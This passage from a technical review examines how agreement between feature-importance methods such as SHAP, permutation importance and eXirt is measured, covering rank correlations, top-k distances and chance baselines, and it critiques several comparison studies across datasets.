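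Features with exactly the same importance usually get the average of the positions they occupy, so 10 features tied for places 11 to 20 all get rank 15.5. The Spearman formula above is then wrong, and the analyst should calculate an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. For Kendall, tau-b adjusts the denominator for ties. If the software instead breaks ties by column order, it will put the unused features in the same order in both lists and create agreement that doesn't come from either method.

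Near-ties are harder to handle, because scores of 0.0011 and 0.0010 get different ranks even if the difference is noise. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues sort each method's scores into buckets before comparing them. They set a threshold for each method from its largest and smallest scores:

τ = (w_max − w_min) / 100

They then go down the sorted list and start a new bucket whenever a score is more than τ below the highest score in the current bucket. Every feature in a bucket gets the bucket's average rank, a treatment of ties they take from *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*.

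For example, with permutation scores of 0.500, 0.120, 0.118, 0.004, 0.001 and 0.000, the threshold is 0.005. The second and third features share a bucket, as do the last three, so the ranks become 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5, 5 and 5. If another method produces the same buckets but reverses the order inside each, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.71 before bucketing and 1 after.

The threshold is 1% of the range, however noisy the scores are. This can hide real differences when one feature dominates. If the top score in the example were 13 instead of 0.5, the threshold would be 0.13 and the other five features would all share a bucket, even though two of them have scores about 30 times as large as the next highest. A threshold based on how much each score varies between repeated runs would be easier to defend but would take more computation.

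Bucketing also needs a rule for breaking ties at the edge of the top k. If 10 features tie for first place and k is 5, the rule determines which five count. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues break ties alphabetically. In one of their tasks, predicting the finishing positions of Formula 1 drivers, a method called mask learning gave several columns, including the one for past finishing positions, the maximum score of 1.0. The other methods ranked that column first, but alphabetical order put it fourth in mask learning's ranking. A top-1 comparison would count a disagreement caused only by the column names.

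### A distance between top-k lists

Top-k overlap ignores order, so two top-10 lists that are reverses of each other get a perfect score. An ordinary rank correlation can't compare lists that contain different features. In *Comparing Top k Lists*, Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) proposed several distances that avoid both problems, with search engines in mind.

The simplest measure for top-k lists extends Spearman's footrule, which is the sum of the absolute differences in rank. It places every item missing from a list at an assumed position ℓ, then calculates the footrule as usual. Fagin and colleagues used ℓ = k + 1 in their experiments. Their method doesn't require the total number of items, which for search results only the search company would know.

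The number of features in a table is known, so Levi-Yosefi and colleagues place the missing ones at the average of all the remaining positions. With N features, this is ℓ = (N + k + 1)/2. They turn the distance into a similarity score:

Similarity = 1 − Σ |σ₁(j) − σ₂(j)| / [2kℓ − k(k + 1)]

Here σ₁(j) and σ₂(j) are feature j's positions in the two lists after this adjustment. The denominator simplifies to kN. For our five features with k = 2, ℓ is 4. C, D and E are at position 4 in both lists, while the positions of A and B each differ by 1, so the similarity is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. For the same two features, overlap is 1 and rank agreement is 0, and 0.8 seems to describe one swap more fairly than either.

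The paper describes the score as running from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for full agreement. That is true for small k, where the two top-k lists can share no features. But when k equals N, two exactly reversed lists still score about 0.5, so a moderate score at large k can mean very poor agreement.

Fagin and colleagues also extend Kendall's measure to top-k lists. When two features both appear in one list and are both missing from the other, their order in the second ranking is unknown, so the analyst chooses a penalty p for the pair, such as 0 to assume agreement or ½ to stay neutral. The resulting distance can violate the triangle inequality. For example, the top-2 lists (A, B) and (A, C) are 1 apart, and (A, C) and (C, D) are 2 apart, but (A, B) and (C, D) are at least 4 apart. The footrule version with a fixed ℓ always satisfies the inequality, which makes it easier to interpret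 when comparing three or more methods.

### Agreement by chance

Two rankings can agree by chance, especially when there are few features. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation*, the correlation between two independent rankings of d features has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/(d − 1). The standard deviation is therefore 1/√(d − 1), which is 0.58 for 4 features and 0.13 for 60.

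With 4 features there are only 24 possible orders. One matches a given ranking exactly, and three differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.8. A random order therefore reaches 0.8 or more one time in six. The table *Probabilities of the Spearman Correlation* gives the same figure, 0.167, and a probability of 0.067 for 5 features, as in our example. With 60 features, 0.8 is about six standard deviations above zero, and chance produces a correlation of 0.13 or more about as often as it produces 0.8 or more with 4 features.

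Raw correlations from datasets with few features and datasets with many are therefore not comparable, and averaging them hides the difference. For example, correlations of 0.8 on a dataset with 4 features and 0.2 on one with 60 average 0.5. Swapping the two values would give the same average but much stronger evidence that the methods agree. In a large comparison, datasets with few features will also tend to have both the highest and the lowest correlations, because their values vary more.

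Top-k measures also don't average zero under chance. Two unrelated rankings of d features have an expected top-k overlap of k/d. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports results at k = 5 for COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset with 7 features. Chance overlap there is 0.71, and the lowest possible value is 0.6, because two sets of 5 features out of 7 must share at least three. An overlap of 0.8 would therefore be only slightly better than chance. On a dataset with 20 features, chance overlap at k = 5 is 0.25, so 0.8 would be far above chance.

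Analysts can correct for chance overlap between two top-k lists by calculating (overlap − k/d) / (1 − k/d), where overlap is the share of the k features that appear in both lists and d is the total number of features. The result is 0 on average for unrelated rankings and 1 for a perfect match. With k = 5, an overlap of 0.8 becomes 0.30 when there are 7 features and 0.73 when there are 20.

The expected rank agreement between two random rankings of d features is 1/d for any k, which is 0.14 for COMPAS and 0.05 for the 20-feature German credit dataset. The same paper found lower rank agreement on German credit and suggested the larger number of features as a possible reason. The difference in chance agreement would account for some of the gap even if the methods were equally consistent on both datasets.

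For the five-feature example, the measures compare with chance as follows:

| Measure | SHAP and LOFO lists | Average for unrelated lists |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 | 0 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.60 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0.20 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0.40 |
| Top-4 overlap | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Rank agreement, k = 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Footrule similarity, k = 2 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

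The top-4 overlap of 0.75 is below the chance average, and is in fact the lowest value possible with five features.

The footrule similarity that Levi-Yosefi and colleagues use also rises with k because of how it is defined. Without ties, unrelated lists have an average similarity of k/N − (k² − 1)/(3N²), which is about 0.10 when k is a tenth of N and 0.67 when k equals N. The paper gives a similarity of 0.68 as an example of disagreement, on a clinical trials database with 140 columns and k at 20%. Unrelated lists would average about 0.19 there, so the two methods agreed far more than chance would predict. At k = 100%, a similarity of 0.68 would be almost exactly the average for unrelated lists.

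Chance-level agreement is easy to exceed because two methods applied to the same model are never really independent. The chance value is useful mainly for putting results from different datasets on a common scale.

### Comparing the scores themselves

Rankings discard the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 produce the same ranking as scores of 0.50, 0.02 and 0.01, but the model relies on two features in the first case and one in the second. When the gaps are tiny, small changes in scores can also cause large changes in rank. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) argues that similar explanations don't always have correlated rankings, and *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends replacing Kendall with Pearson correlation between the scores for this reason. Both papers study explanations of language models, where the features are words.

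Pearson correlation has its own weakness because one large score can dominate it. Suppose two methods both give income a score of 10. One gives the other four features 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them the same scores in reverse. Pearson correlation is 0.999 and Spearman is 0. Pearson is better for checking whether the methods agree that income dominates, but it is useless for choosing a second feature. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar conflict between the two correlations and uses a mixture of both when training models to produce explanations that agree.

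Global scores also differ in how they scale with a feature's effect. Suppose a linear model has independent features of equal variance, and income has twice the coefficient of age. Mean absolute SHAP gives income twice the score of age, but permutation importance under squared error gives it four times the score, because the error grows with the square of the effect. The two methods rank the features identically and their scores differ only in scaling, which is a good reason to keep rank measures as the main comparison between SHAP and loss-based methods.

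Levi-Yosefi and colleagues compare the distribution of scores as well as the ranks. They take absolute scores and rescale them so that each method's smallest is 0 and its largest is 1:

w̃ⱼ = (|wⱼ| − min |w|) / (max |w| − min |w|)

One plot shows the share of columns in each part of the rescaled score range, so a reader can see whether a method concentrates importance in a few columns or spreads it widely. In regression tasks, for example, mask learning gave many more columns a score between 0.9 and 1.0 than the other methods did. A second plot shows each column's rescaled score under every method, which reveals whether a difference in rank reflects a large or trivial gap in score.

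This rescaling forces the lowest score to 0, even if that feature matters a good deal. In the two-feature example from the previous section, every method would give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Dividing each score by the total instead preserves the scores' relative sizes, so x₂ gets 42% of the importance under conditional SHAP, 41% under conditional SAGE and none under LOFO. Shares are harder to interpret when some scores are negative.

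## What did the comparison of six tools on 41 datasets find?

Ribeiro and colleagues compared six ranking tools in *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?* (2021) and found that the tools often ranked the same model's features very differently. They concluded that dataset complexity was the main cause. Their evidence is weak, mainly because the groups of datasets they compared also differ greatly in their number of features, which by itself affects rank correlations.

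### How the study worked

Ribeiro and colleagues took 41 datasets from OpenML, a public repository of machine learning data, choosing from the most used ones with a two-class label and no missing values. They converted categories to numbers, rescaled every feature from 0 to 1, and used 70% of the rows for training and 30% for testing. For each dataset they tuned and trained one random forest and one gradient boosting model. They also tried newer algorithms such as LightGBM and CatBoost, but some of the tools couldn't handle those models.

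This gave 82 models. Each of the six tools (CIU, dalex, ELI5, Lofo, SHAP and Skater) ranked the features of every model, which produced 492 rankings. The abstract gives the total as 592, which must be a misprint because 82 × 6 is 492. The authors then calculated the Spearman correlation for each of the 15 pairs of tools on every model. If dalex computes permutation importance, as its documentation indicates, only three of those pairs compare SHAP, permutation importance and leave-one-feature-out with each other.

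To see whether the type of dataset mattered, the authors took 15 properties of each dataset from OpenML, such as the number of rows, the share of numeric features and the balance between the two classes. They grouped the datasets with k-means, which assigns each item to the group with the nearest average. This produced clusters of 21, 17 and 3 datasets. They dropped the cluster of three (datasets on chess, phishing websites and heart scans) as too small, so the results cover 38 datasets and 76 models.

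The paper describes the datasets in cluster 0 as complex, with more features and rows than average, mostly numeric features, and unbalanced classes. It describes those in cluster 1 as simple, with the opposite profile.

### Low correlations in one cluster, scattered ones in the other

In cluster 0, most pairs of tools had low or negligible correlations that varied little from dataset to dataset. This was true for both learning algorithms, although the correlations for some pairs, including SHAP and Lofo, varied more with gradient boosting. In cluster 1, the correlations varied widely, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

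Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of possible rankings. They argue that a model of a simple dataset has few, or only one, so the tools tend to find the same ranking, while a model of a complex dataset has many, so the tools find different ones. They propose calling the two types of model "Ensemble-Tree Models with Simple Explainabilities" and "Ensemble-Tree Models with Complex Explainabilities".

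The negative correlations in cluster 1 don't fit this explanation. If a dataset allowed only one ranking, every pair of tools would have a correlation close to 1. A strong negative correlation means that one tool ranked the features in nearly the reverse order of another, which is a worse disagreement than anything typical of cluster 0. The tools' agreement was much less predictable on the "simple" datasets than on those in cluster 0.

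### Which datasets were the complex ones?

The paper lists the datasets of each type for other researchers to use, but the lists contradict its description of the clusters. The "complex" list includes Haberman, a dataset on survival after breast cancer surgery, and the banknote authentication and blood transfusion datasets. According to the dataset table in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), Haberman has only three features and the other two have four each. The "simple" list includes an ozone-level dataset with 72 features and a spam dataset with 57. The median number of features is 8 for the 21 "complex" datasets and 37 for the 17 "simple" ones.

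The lists are probably swapped. Most of the 17 "simple" datasets also have the numeric features and unbalanced classes described for the complex cluster. In the ozone data, for example, the smaller class makes up 6% of the rows, compared with 44% in the banknote data, according to *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019).

A follow-up by the same group, *Explanations Based on Item Response Theory (eXirt)* (Ribeiro Filho, Cardoso and colleagues, 2022), also suggests a swap. It grouped the 41 datasets again, and 13 of the 17 ended up together in a cluster that the paper describes as having many features and unbalanced classes. The correlations in that cluster were mostly very weak, as in the original cluster 0.

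However, the 2021 paper also reports 21 datasets in cluster 0, which matches the printed lists and not the description, so the mistake is probably more than a misplaced heading. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, and running it again can swap the numbers 0 and 1, which would produce this kind of mix-up. Anyone who wants to use the lists should first check them against the table of dataset properties and the profile of each cluster in the authors' public repository.

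It is safer to describe the groups by their number of features. The rest of this analysis assumes that the low, tightly grouped correlations came from the group of 17 datasets, most of which have many features, and the scattered ones from the group of 21, most of which have few.

### What do the clusters separate?

The three clusters, chosen after trying between 2 and 20, are not very distinct. Their average silhouette score is 0.28. This score compares each dataset's distance from the rest of its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. It is close to 1 when clusters are far apart and 0 when a dataset lies on the border between two. By a common rule of thumb, values from about 0.25 to 0.5 indicate weak structure that could be artificial.

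In the follow-up, Ribeiro Filho and colleagues again used 15 properties but chose four clusters, with a score of 0.35. Four datasets with many features (sonar, spambase, QSAR biodegradation and steel plates) were now grouped with datasets that mostly have few, and the customer churn dataset moved the other way. A dataset's type therefore depends partly on the details of the clustering.

The properties are also a poor measure of complexity. Three of the 15 are the majority class percentage, the minority class percentage and the class entropy. With two classes, any one of these determines the other two, so k-means in effect counts class balance three times. About half the properties describe the mix of numeric, binary and categorical features. Autocorrelation depends on how often neighbouring rows have the same label, so reordering the rows would change it.

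None of the properties measures how complicated the relationship between the features and the label is. For example, the artificial dataset monks-problems-2 has six features, and its label is positive when exactly two of them take their first value, so the effect of each feature depends on all the others. A small table like this can be much harder to explain than a large one in which the label depends on a few features separately.

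The properties also leave out correlation between features, which is a more plausible cause of disagreement. Nine of the 17 datasets in the many-feature group (kc1, kc2, kc3, mc1, mw1, pc1, pc2, pc3 and pc4) come from one family of software-defect data. *CLIMB* (2025), a benchmark for unbalanced data, describes pc4 as NASA data on defects in flight software, with measures of code complexity as features. Such measures tend to rise together because a longer program usually has more branches, operators and comments. If the tools handle correlated features differently, these nine datasets could produce low correlations between the tools' rankings for reasons largely unrelated to size or class balance. Counting the family once leaves nine separate data sources instead of 17.

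A stronger test would use simulated data and vary one property at a time. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) did this for SHAP and LIME, another local explanation method, in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. They measured how much explanations agreed across models with nearly the same accuracy, not across tools. Adding interactions or nonlinear terms made the models' predictions agree less, by about 17% for each extra interaction, but neither had a consistent effect on how much the explanations agreed. The number of features had no consistent effect either. Only correlation between features had a statistically significant effect on agreement between explanations, and it was small. Complexity may still affect agreement between tools, but these results are a reason not to assume that it does.

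### How much could the number of features explain?

The previous section gave the standard deviation of the correlation between unrelated rankings of d features as 1/√(d − 1). This is 0.17 for 37 features and 0.38 for 8, the median feature counts of the two groups. With the actual feature counts, the standard deviation is about 0.22 over the 17 datasets with many features and 0.41 over the 21 with few. We would therefore expect the boxplots to be nearly twice as wide for the group with few features even if the tools ranked features at random.

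Chance also explains the strongly negative correlations, because unrelated rankings of four features, as in the banknote data, reach −0.8 as often as 0.8. The Haberman data has only three features, so the only possible correlations without ties are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and every pair of tools must appear to agree or disagree substantially.

The number of features can also affect the average correlation, because noise in the order of unimportant features lowers it. If only three features matter, and the tools rank those three first in the same order but the rest at random, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.76 with 8 features and 0.22 with 37. Top-k overlap would have helped separate this effect from real disagreement, but the study used only Spearman.

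Ribeiro and colleagues coloured the points in their boxplots by the number of features and concluded that the correlations "are not a function of the number of attributes". But they judged this by eye, and a difference in spread can be hard to see even when the colours look mixed. They also looked within each cluster, but this helps little because the number of features varies mostly between clusters.

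Multiplying each correlation by √(d − 1), where d is the number of features, would put the datasets on the same scale. A correlation of 0.3 with 37 features becomes 1.8, and a correlation of 0.5 with 8 features becomes 1.3, so the "low" correlation is stronger evidence of agreement than the "moderate" one. The paper shows the spread only in boxplots, so someone would need the underlying correlations to work out how much of the difference between the clusters remains after this adjustment. Until someone does this, that difference is poor evidence that complexity causes disagreement.

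### Are the correlations suspiciously low?

Chance explains why correlations are tightly grouped when there are many features, but not why they are so close to zero. All six tools examined the same trained model or retrained versions of it. If a model depends heavily on some features and hardly at all on others, most tools should rank the first group higher. Yet in the paper's example, a gradient boosting model for a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, the correlations between the tools' rankings are near zero. Correlated features and near-ties in importance would reduce agreement, but agreement this low is still surprising.

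One possible explanation is a coding mistake. The paper says it chose Spearman's correlation because this measure considers the "ranks (positions)" in which values, here the features, may appear. This wording could mean that the code numbered the features and correlated the two ordered lists position by position. The correct method is to correlate the features' ranks in one list with their ranks in the other.

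The difference can be large. Suppose one tool ranks five numbered features in the order 1, 5, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. Only the top two features are swapped, so the Spearman correlation between the rankings is 0.9, but correlating the two lists of feature numbers as written gives −0.6. Over many datasets, this mistake would make the results look like chance even when the tools mostly agree. The correlations would be close to zero for datasets with many features and widely scattered for datasets with few.

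There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the published code would show whether it did. Comparing ELI5 with dalex would be another check. The follow-up describes ELI5 as measuring how much performance falls when a feature is unavailable in the test data, which is permutation importance. If the 2021 study used ELI5 this way, rather than for its default gain scores, the two tools were computing almost the same quantity and should agree closely on most datasets. A low correlation between them would suggest noise or a fault in the code.

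Repeating the whole study would be harder. Skater is now closed source, according to Ribeiro Filho and colleagues, and little information is available about how it works. Ribeiro and colleagues left CIU out of their later study of perturbed data because its updated library apparently no longer produced rankings.

### The follow-up and eXirt

Ribeiro Filho and colleagues reused the 41 datasets and six tools to introduce a seventh tool, eXirt. They trained four models on each dataset, one each with LightGBM, CatBoost, random forest and gradient boosting. Each tool ranked the features of all 164 models, which gave 984 rankings from the six existing tools and 164 from eXirt.

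EXirt is based on item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. The theory estimates the ability of each person and the properties of each question. In eXirt, the rows of the test data are the questions, and the model answers each one correctly or incorrectly. To get many exam takers from one model, eXirt changes one feature at a time in seven ways, such as setting all its values to zero or reversing the order of the column. Each change produces a new set of answers, so d features give 7d + 1 exam takers, including the unaltered model. The probability that an exam taker with ability θ gets a row right is

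P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the row's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong exam takers from weak ones, and c is the chance of getting it right by guessing. For each feature, eXirt averages an ability-based score over the seven changes. A low average means that the model did badly without the feature's true values, so the feature ranks high. Like permutation importance, eXirt uses the labels, disturbs one feature at a time and never retrains the model.

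The eXirt method may be unreliable for datasets with few features. The paper notes that item response theory is accurate with more than 100 exam takers, and eXirt reaches that number only when a dataset has at least 15 features. Eighteen of the 41 datasets have fewer. Two of the seven changes also have the same effect on tree models. The features run from 0 to 1, so reversing a feature's sign makes all its values zero or negative, and the trees then make the same predictions as if the feature were zero in every row.

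For each cluster, the paper reports how closely eXirt's rankings matched those of the other tools. Where the models' performance differed, it focuses on the more accurate ones. It also highlights the comparisons with the lowest p-values. The table orders the clusters by their median number of features.

| Cluster profile | Datasets | Median number of features | Median Spearman correlations with eXirt |
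|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes, few numeric features | 7 | 6 | 0.44 with Skater (CatBoost); 0.38 with SHAP (LightGBM) |
| Few rows, few non-numeric features | 17 | 10 | 0.29 with SHAP (LightGBM); 0.20 with SHAP (random forest); 0.20 with CIU (LightGBM); 0.07 with CIU (CatBoost) |
| Mostly binary features | 3 | 30 | Very weak, below about 0.2 |
| Unbalanced classes, many numeric features | 14 | 36 | Mostly very weak, below about 0.2 |

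The highlighted correlations fall as the number of features rises, as we would expect from the number of features alone. The follow-up partly acknowledges this, saying that more features allow more possible rankings and that this affects the correlations. The 2021 paper had dismissed the number of features as an explanation.

Even the highest figure, 0.44, is not strong evidence of agreement. It is the median over seven datasets, most of them very small, and the median for unrelated rankings would vary by about 0.2 in either direction. It is also the highest of 12 comparisons in that cluster, which covered two models and six tools. The median p-value was 0.11, which the paper wrongly converts into a confidence of 88%. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong if the rankings were unrelated, so it doesn't measure how likely the rankings are to be related.

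The follow-up extends the finding of low agreement to LightGBM and CatBoost, which the first study couldn't include. But it doesn't independently confirm that finding, because it uses the same datasets and tools and describes its use of Spearman correlation in almost the same words. A fault in the first study's correlations could therefore have carried over to the second.

Two examples in the follow-up show that tools can agree on the leading features even when their full rankings differ. For a CatBoost model of the German credit data, all seven tools ranked the loan's duration and the status of the applicant's checking account near the top. For a LightGBM model of the diabetes data, they all did the same with blood glucose and body mass index. The authors chose these two models partly because their correlations were relatively high, so they may not be typical.

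Ribeiro Filho and colleagues treat eXirt's low correlations with the other tools as evidence that it offers a new perspective on a model, but a tool that ranked features at random would also have low correlations with them. When eXirt agrees with the other tools on the leading features, the researchers take this as a sign that its explanations are sound, so they count both agreement and disagreement in its favour. They also write that one method cannot simply be called better or worse than another, and that only specialists in each dataset's subject could make that judgement. They didn't ask any specialists to judge the rankings, so the study provides no evidence that eXirt's rankings are more accurate than those of the six older tools.

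## What have other comparisons across datasets found?

Most other comparisons report far more agreement than the study of six tools on 41 datasets. In the most careful of them, SHAP and permutation importance usually rank the same feature first and put most of the others in a similar order. The results are hard to combine because the studies compare different methods and measure agreement differently. Some remove correlated features first, and two test methods that their own authors invented.

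### SHAP and permutation importance on the same model

The clearest evidence on this pair comes from an older study in software engineering. In *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers*, Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which parts of a program contain defects. They kept 18 of 101 public datasets, each with at least 10 defects per feature. They removed strongly correlated features, tuned six types of classifier, and trained each one 100 times on resampled rows. They then discarded a rule-based tree because it predicted too poorly, which left logistic regression, a neural network, a single decision tree, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees.

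A statistical test combined the 100 sets of scores into one ranking, giving features the same rank when their average scores barely differed. This removes much of the noise and many of the near-ties that would otherwise lower a rank correlation.

The Kendall correlations between SHAP and permutation importance ranged from 0.5 to 1, and all were above 0.6 except the one for the random forest on the Prop-4 dataset. The two methods usually ranked the same feature first. The study compared their top three features using Jaccard similarity. The median over the classifiers was above 0.75, which the study calls "large", for 16 of the 18 datasets. Without ties, two lists of three features can only score 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so a score above 0.75 means that both methods picked the same three.

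The 18 datasets are less varied than 18 unrelated programs would be. Seven are versions or components of the Eclipse programming tool, five belong to the Prop family, and two are versions of a program called Xalan. Rajbahadur and colleagues caution that calling the two methods interchangeable would be an overstatement, because even a small change in rank could change which code a team tests first.

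Flora and colleagues found weaker agreement on weather data, with more features and a wider mix of methods. Three of their models were logistic regressions that used 113 features of a forecast storm to predict tornadoes, severe hail or severe wind. The fourth was a random forest that used 30 features to predict whether a road would freeze. The methods included SHAP, LIME, logistic regression coefficients and several forms of permutation importance, one of which starts with every feature shuffled and restores them one at a time.

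On average, two methods shared 6 of their top 10 features but put only 2 or 3 in the same position. Unrelated rankings would share about 1 of their top 10 when there are 113 features and about 3 when there are 30, so 6 is well above chance. This average covers many pairs of methods, so SHAP and permutation importance may have agreed more or less than that.

### Scores built into the model

Many classifiers have a built-in importance score, such as the size of the coefficients in a logistic regression. Rajbahadur and colleagues compared these scores with SHAP and permutation importance. The median Kendall correlation was above 0.6 for the random forest and the gradient-boosted trees, moderate for the neural network, and 0.3 or less for logistic regression and the single tree.

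They also compared the five built-in rankings with one another using Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. W ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 over the 18 datasets, with a median of 0.27. Five unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.20, so on a typical dataset the built-in rankings agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. No dataset had the same top feature in all five rankings.

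This comparison mixes differences between the importance scores with differences between the models. Each built-in score belongs to a different classifier, and the five classifiers may rely on different features. Ranking the features of all five with SHAP and calculating the same W would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

Researchers often switch between these scores without explaining why. Of 29 software-engineering studies that Rajbahadur and colleagues surveyed, only four gave a reason for choosing their importance method. One study found that measures of a program's network structure were strongly related to defects. A later study found the relationship negligible, possibly because it used a different importance method.

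### Removing features before ranking them

Rajbahadur and colleagues suspected that feature interactions caused the disagreement over built-in scores. They used a statistic that estimates how much of a feature's effect depends on other features, and found that between two and eight features in every dataset interacted noticeably with the rest. To remove the interactions, they tried correlation-based feature selection, which keeps a set of features that relate strongly to the label and weakly to each other.

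The overlap in the top three features between built-in scores and both SHAP and permutation importance then rose by at least one category for all five classifiers. Those two methods now had a large overlap with each other on every dataset. The built-in rankings still agreed poorly with one another, and their agreement on the top feature improved on only 4 of the 18 datasets.

But this procedure removes features, which raises agreement by itself. Two unrelated rankings share 30% of their top three on average when there are 10 features, and 60% when there are 5. A fairer test would compare the resulting agreement with the agreement after dropping the same number of features at random.

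The study's simulation is also less convincing than it looks. It used 1,500 rows and 11 features. The label depended on five of the features, with weights of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 0.5, and the other six were noise. Every method ranked the top three correctly. Rajbahadur and colleagues then added three interactions, each the product of two of the top three features. SHAP and permutation importance still agreed on the top three, but the built-in scores no longer had any top-three feature in common.

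Each of those products had a weight of only 1. Since the features all have a variance of 1, the interactions supply 3 of the signal's 534.5 units of variance, or about 0.6%. Such a small change seems unlikely to greatly reorder the rankings of well-trained models, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2*, removed features to reduce correlation. They first dropped some by hand, including many storm features that correlated at 0.7 or more with others. They then fitted a penalised logistic regression, which sets the coefficients of redundant features to zero, and dropped those features too. This cut the storm models from 113 features to between 13 and about 30, and the road model from 30 to 11, with almost no loss of predictive skill.

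After this, the spread in a feature's ranks across methods fell by a factor of 2 to 10. Much of the fall could reflect the shorter lists, because two methods can't place a feature 50 ranks apart in a list of 13. For unrelated rankings, the spread is proportional to the length of the list, so these cuts would reduce it by a factor of about 3 to 9 even if the methods agreed no better than before. Dividing the spread by the number of features would give a fairer measure.

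There is better evidence that correlation had distorted permutation importance in particular. In tests of how well each ranking reflected the features' contributions to performance, permutation importance generally did worse than SHAP before the reduction, but its ordinary form did best afterwards.

In both studies, getting better agreement required training a new model. If a bank has already deployed a model with 113 features, better agreement about a 30-feature replacement doesn't show which features the deployed model relies on.

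### Methods that share a removal rule

Two methods are more likely to agree if they simulate missing features in the same way. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues accounted for this in their 2026 study of four databases. The databases have 21 to 140 columns and cover clinical trials, physics papers, Formula 1 races and social events. Each database had one classification task and one regression task. The researchers trained two kinds of neural network for each task, which gave 16 models.

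Their simplest method, single-column ablation, replaces a column with its mean or most common value and records the average size of the change in the predictions. Unlike permutation importance, it doesn't use labels, and unlike LOFO, it doesn't retrain the model. They also estimated Shapley values with KernelSHAP and with Monte Carlo sampling, which averages a column's effect over random orders of the columns.

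All three methods used the same replacement values and measured the same change in predictions. The ablation score is therefore one of the terms that the Shapley value averages, namely the effect of removing a column while all the others are present. The three rankings mostly agreed, which isn't surprising. A fourth method, mask learning, often gave a different ranking. It looks for a small set of columns that together can reproduce the predictions, and it replaces values with random draws.

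Agreement was clearly higher for regression than for classification with both kinds of network. Four tasks of each type is a small sample, but every database supplied one of each, so differences between the databases can't easily explain the gap. One possible cause is that the classification scores measured changes in probabilities. Flora and colleagues point out that features interact in a logistic regression's probabilities, even though the model adds up their effects before converting the total to a probability. Ablation and Shapley values treat interactions differently, so these interactions could lower their agreement.

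The two Shapley estimators should approach the same values, yet their rankings differed noticeably for at least 5 of the 16 models. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues checked that both sets of scores had stopped changing much, and concluded that the difference was inherent in the estimators. Estimation error seems a more likely cause. All five models belong to the two widest databases, with 140 and 128 columns. KernelSHAP used 3,000 sets of columns for each model, but 140 columns already form 9,730 pairs. The Monte Carlo scores are running averages, which can look settled simply because each new sample changes them less.

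### New methods compared with SHAP

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reports some of the highest correlations, but it compares SHAP with a method it introduces itself. The method splits a model's output into main effects, which each depend on one feature, and interactions. The paper ranks features by the mean absolute size of their main effects and compares this with the ranking by mean absolute SHAP for the same model and rows, using no labels for either ranking.

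The average Spearman correlation was 0.91 with TreeSHAP, and 0.93 with both KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, an estimator for neural networks. The five datasets have only 8 to 14 features each. The paper excluded a sixth dataset, with 81 features, from this comparison, partly because of the computation required.

On the California housing and Pima diabetes datasets, which have eight features each, all three correlations were 0.976, meaning that only one pair of adjacent features had swapped places. On electrical grid stability data, all the methods separated eight important features from four minor ones. That separation would give an expected correlation of 0.67 even if the order within each group were random, and the actual correlations were between 0.89 and 0.97.

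The lowest correlation, 0.76, was with TreeSHAP on the bicycle rental data, and is due to a single feature, apparently the day of the week. It ranks third under TreeSHAP, with 9.9% of the total importance, but seventh by main effects, with 1.5%. The other seven features are in the same order in both lists. The day probably matters mostly in combination with the hour, because commuters ride at rush hour on working days. SHAP gives the day a share of that interaction, which the day's main effect excludes.

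Feature rankings based on the published KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP scores for the same neural networks have an average Spearman correlation of 0.99. This is a useful reference point for how closely two methods agree when they estimate nearly the same quantity.

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, also tested a method of their own, the correlation impact ratio. It measures how consistently a feature and the model's output move in the same direction:

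Score = ½ × [1 + Σ x̃ᵢỹᵢ / Σ |x̃ᵢỹᵢ|]

Here x̃ᵢ and ỹᵢ are the feature's value and the model's output for row i, after subtracting a typical value from each. A score of 1 means they always move together, 0.5 means no consistent direction, and 0 means they always move in opposite directions. Ranking features from highest score to lowest therefore puts one that strongly lowers the prediction below an irrelevant one. Ranking by distance from 0.5 would avoid this.

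The study uses 29 benchmarks that include text, images, signals and tables, with some of the data generated for the study. However, most of its agreement figures compare the new method with itself on fewer rows, and even that agreement is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes near-perfect overlap in the top eight features on most datasets with 20–40% of the rows, but in the paper's list of the datasets with the best agreement, the overlap falls from 1.00 to 0.26 by fifth place. For datasets with eight features or fewer, such as California housing, the top-eight overlap is 1 by definition.

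The direct comparison with other methods consists of two Kendall correlations, 0.82 with SHAP and 0.51 with LIME. The paper doesn't name the datasets behind them or make clear which formula produced them. In the same set of checks, a wave-shaped relationship scores 0.0046. The paper treats this as a failure to detect the relationship, but under the formula above, an undetected relationship should score about 0.5.

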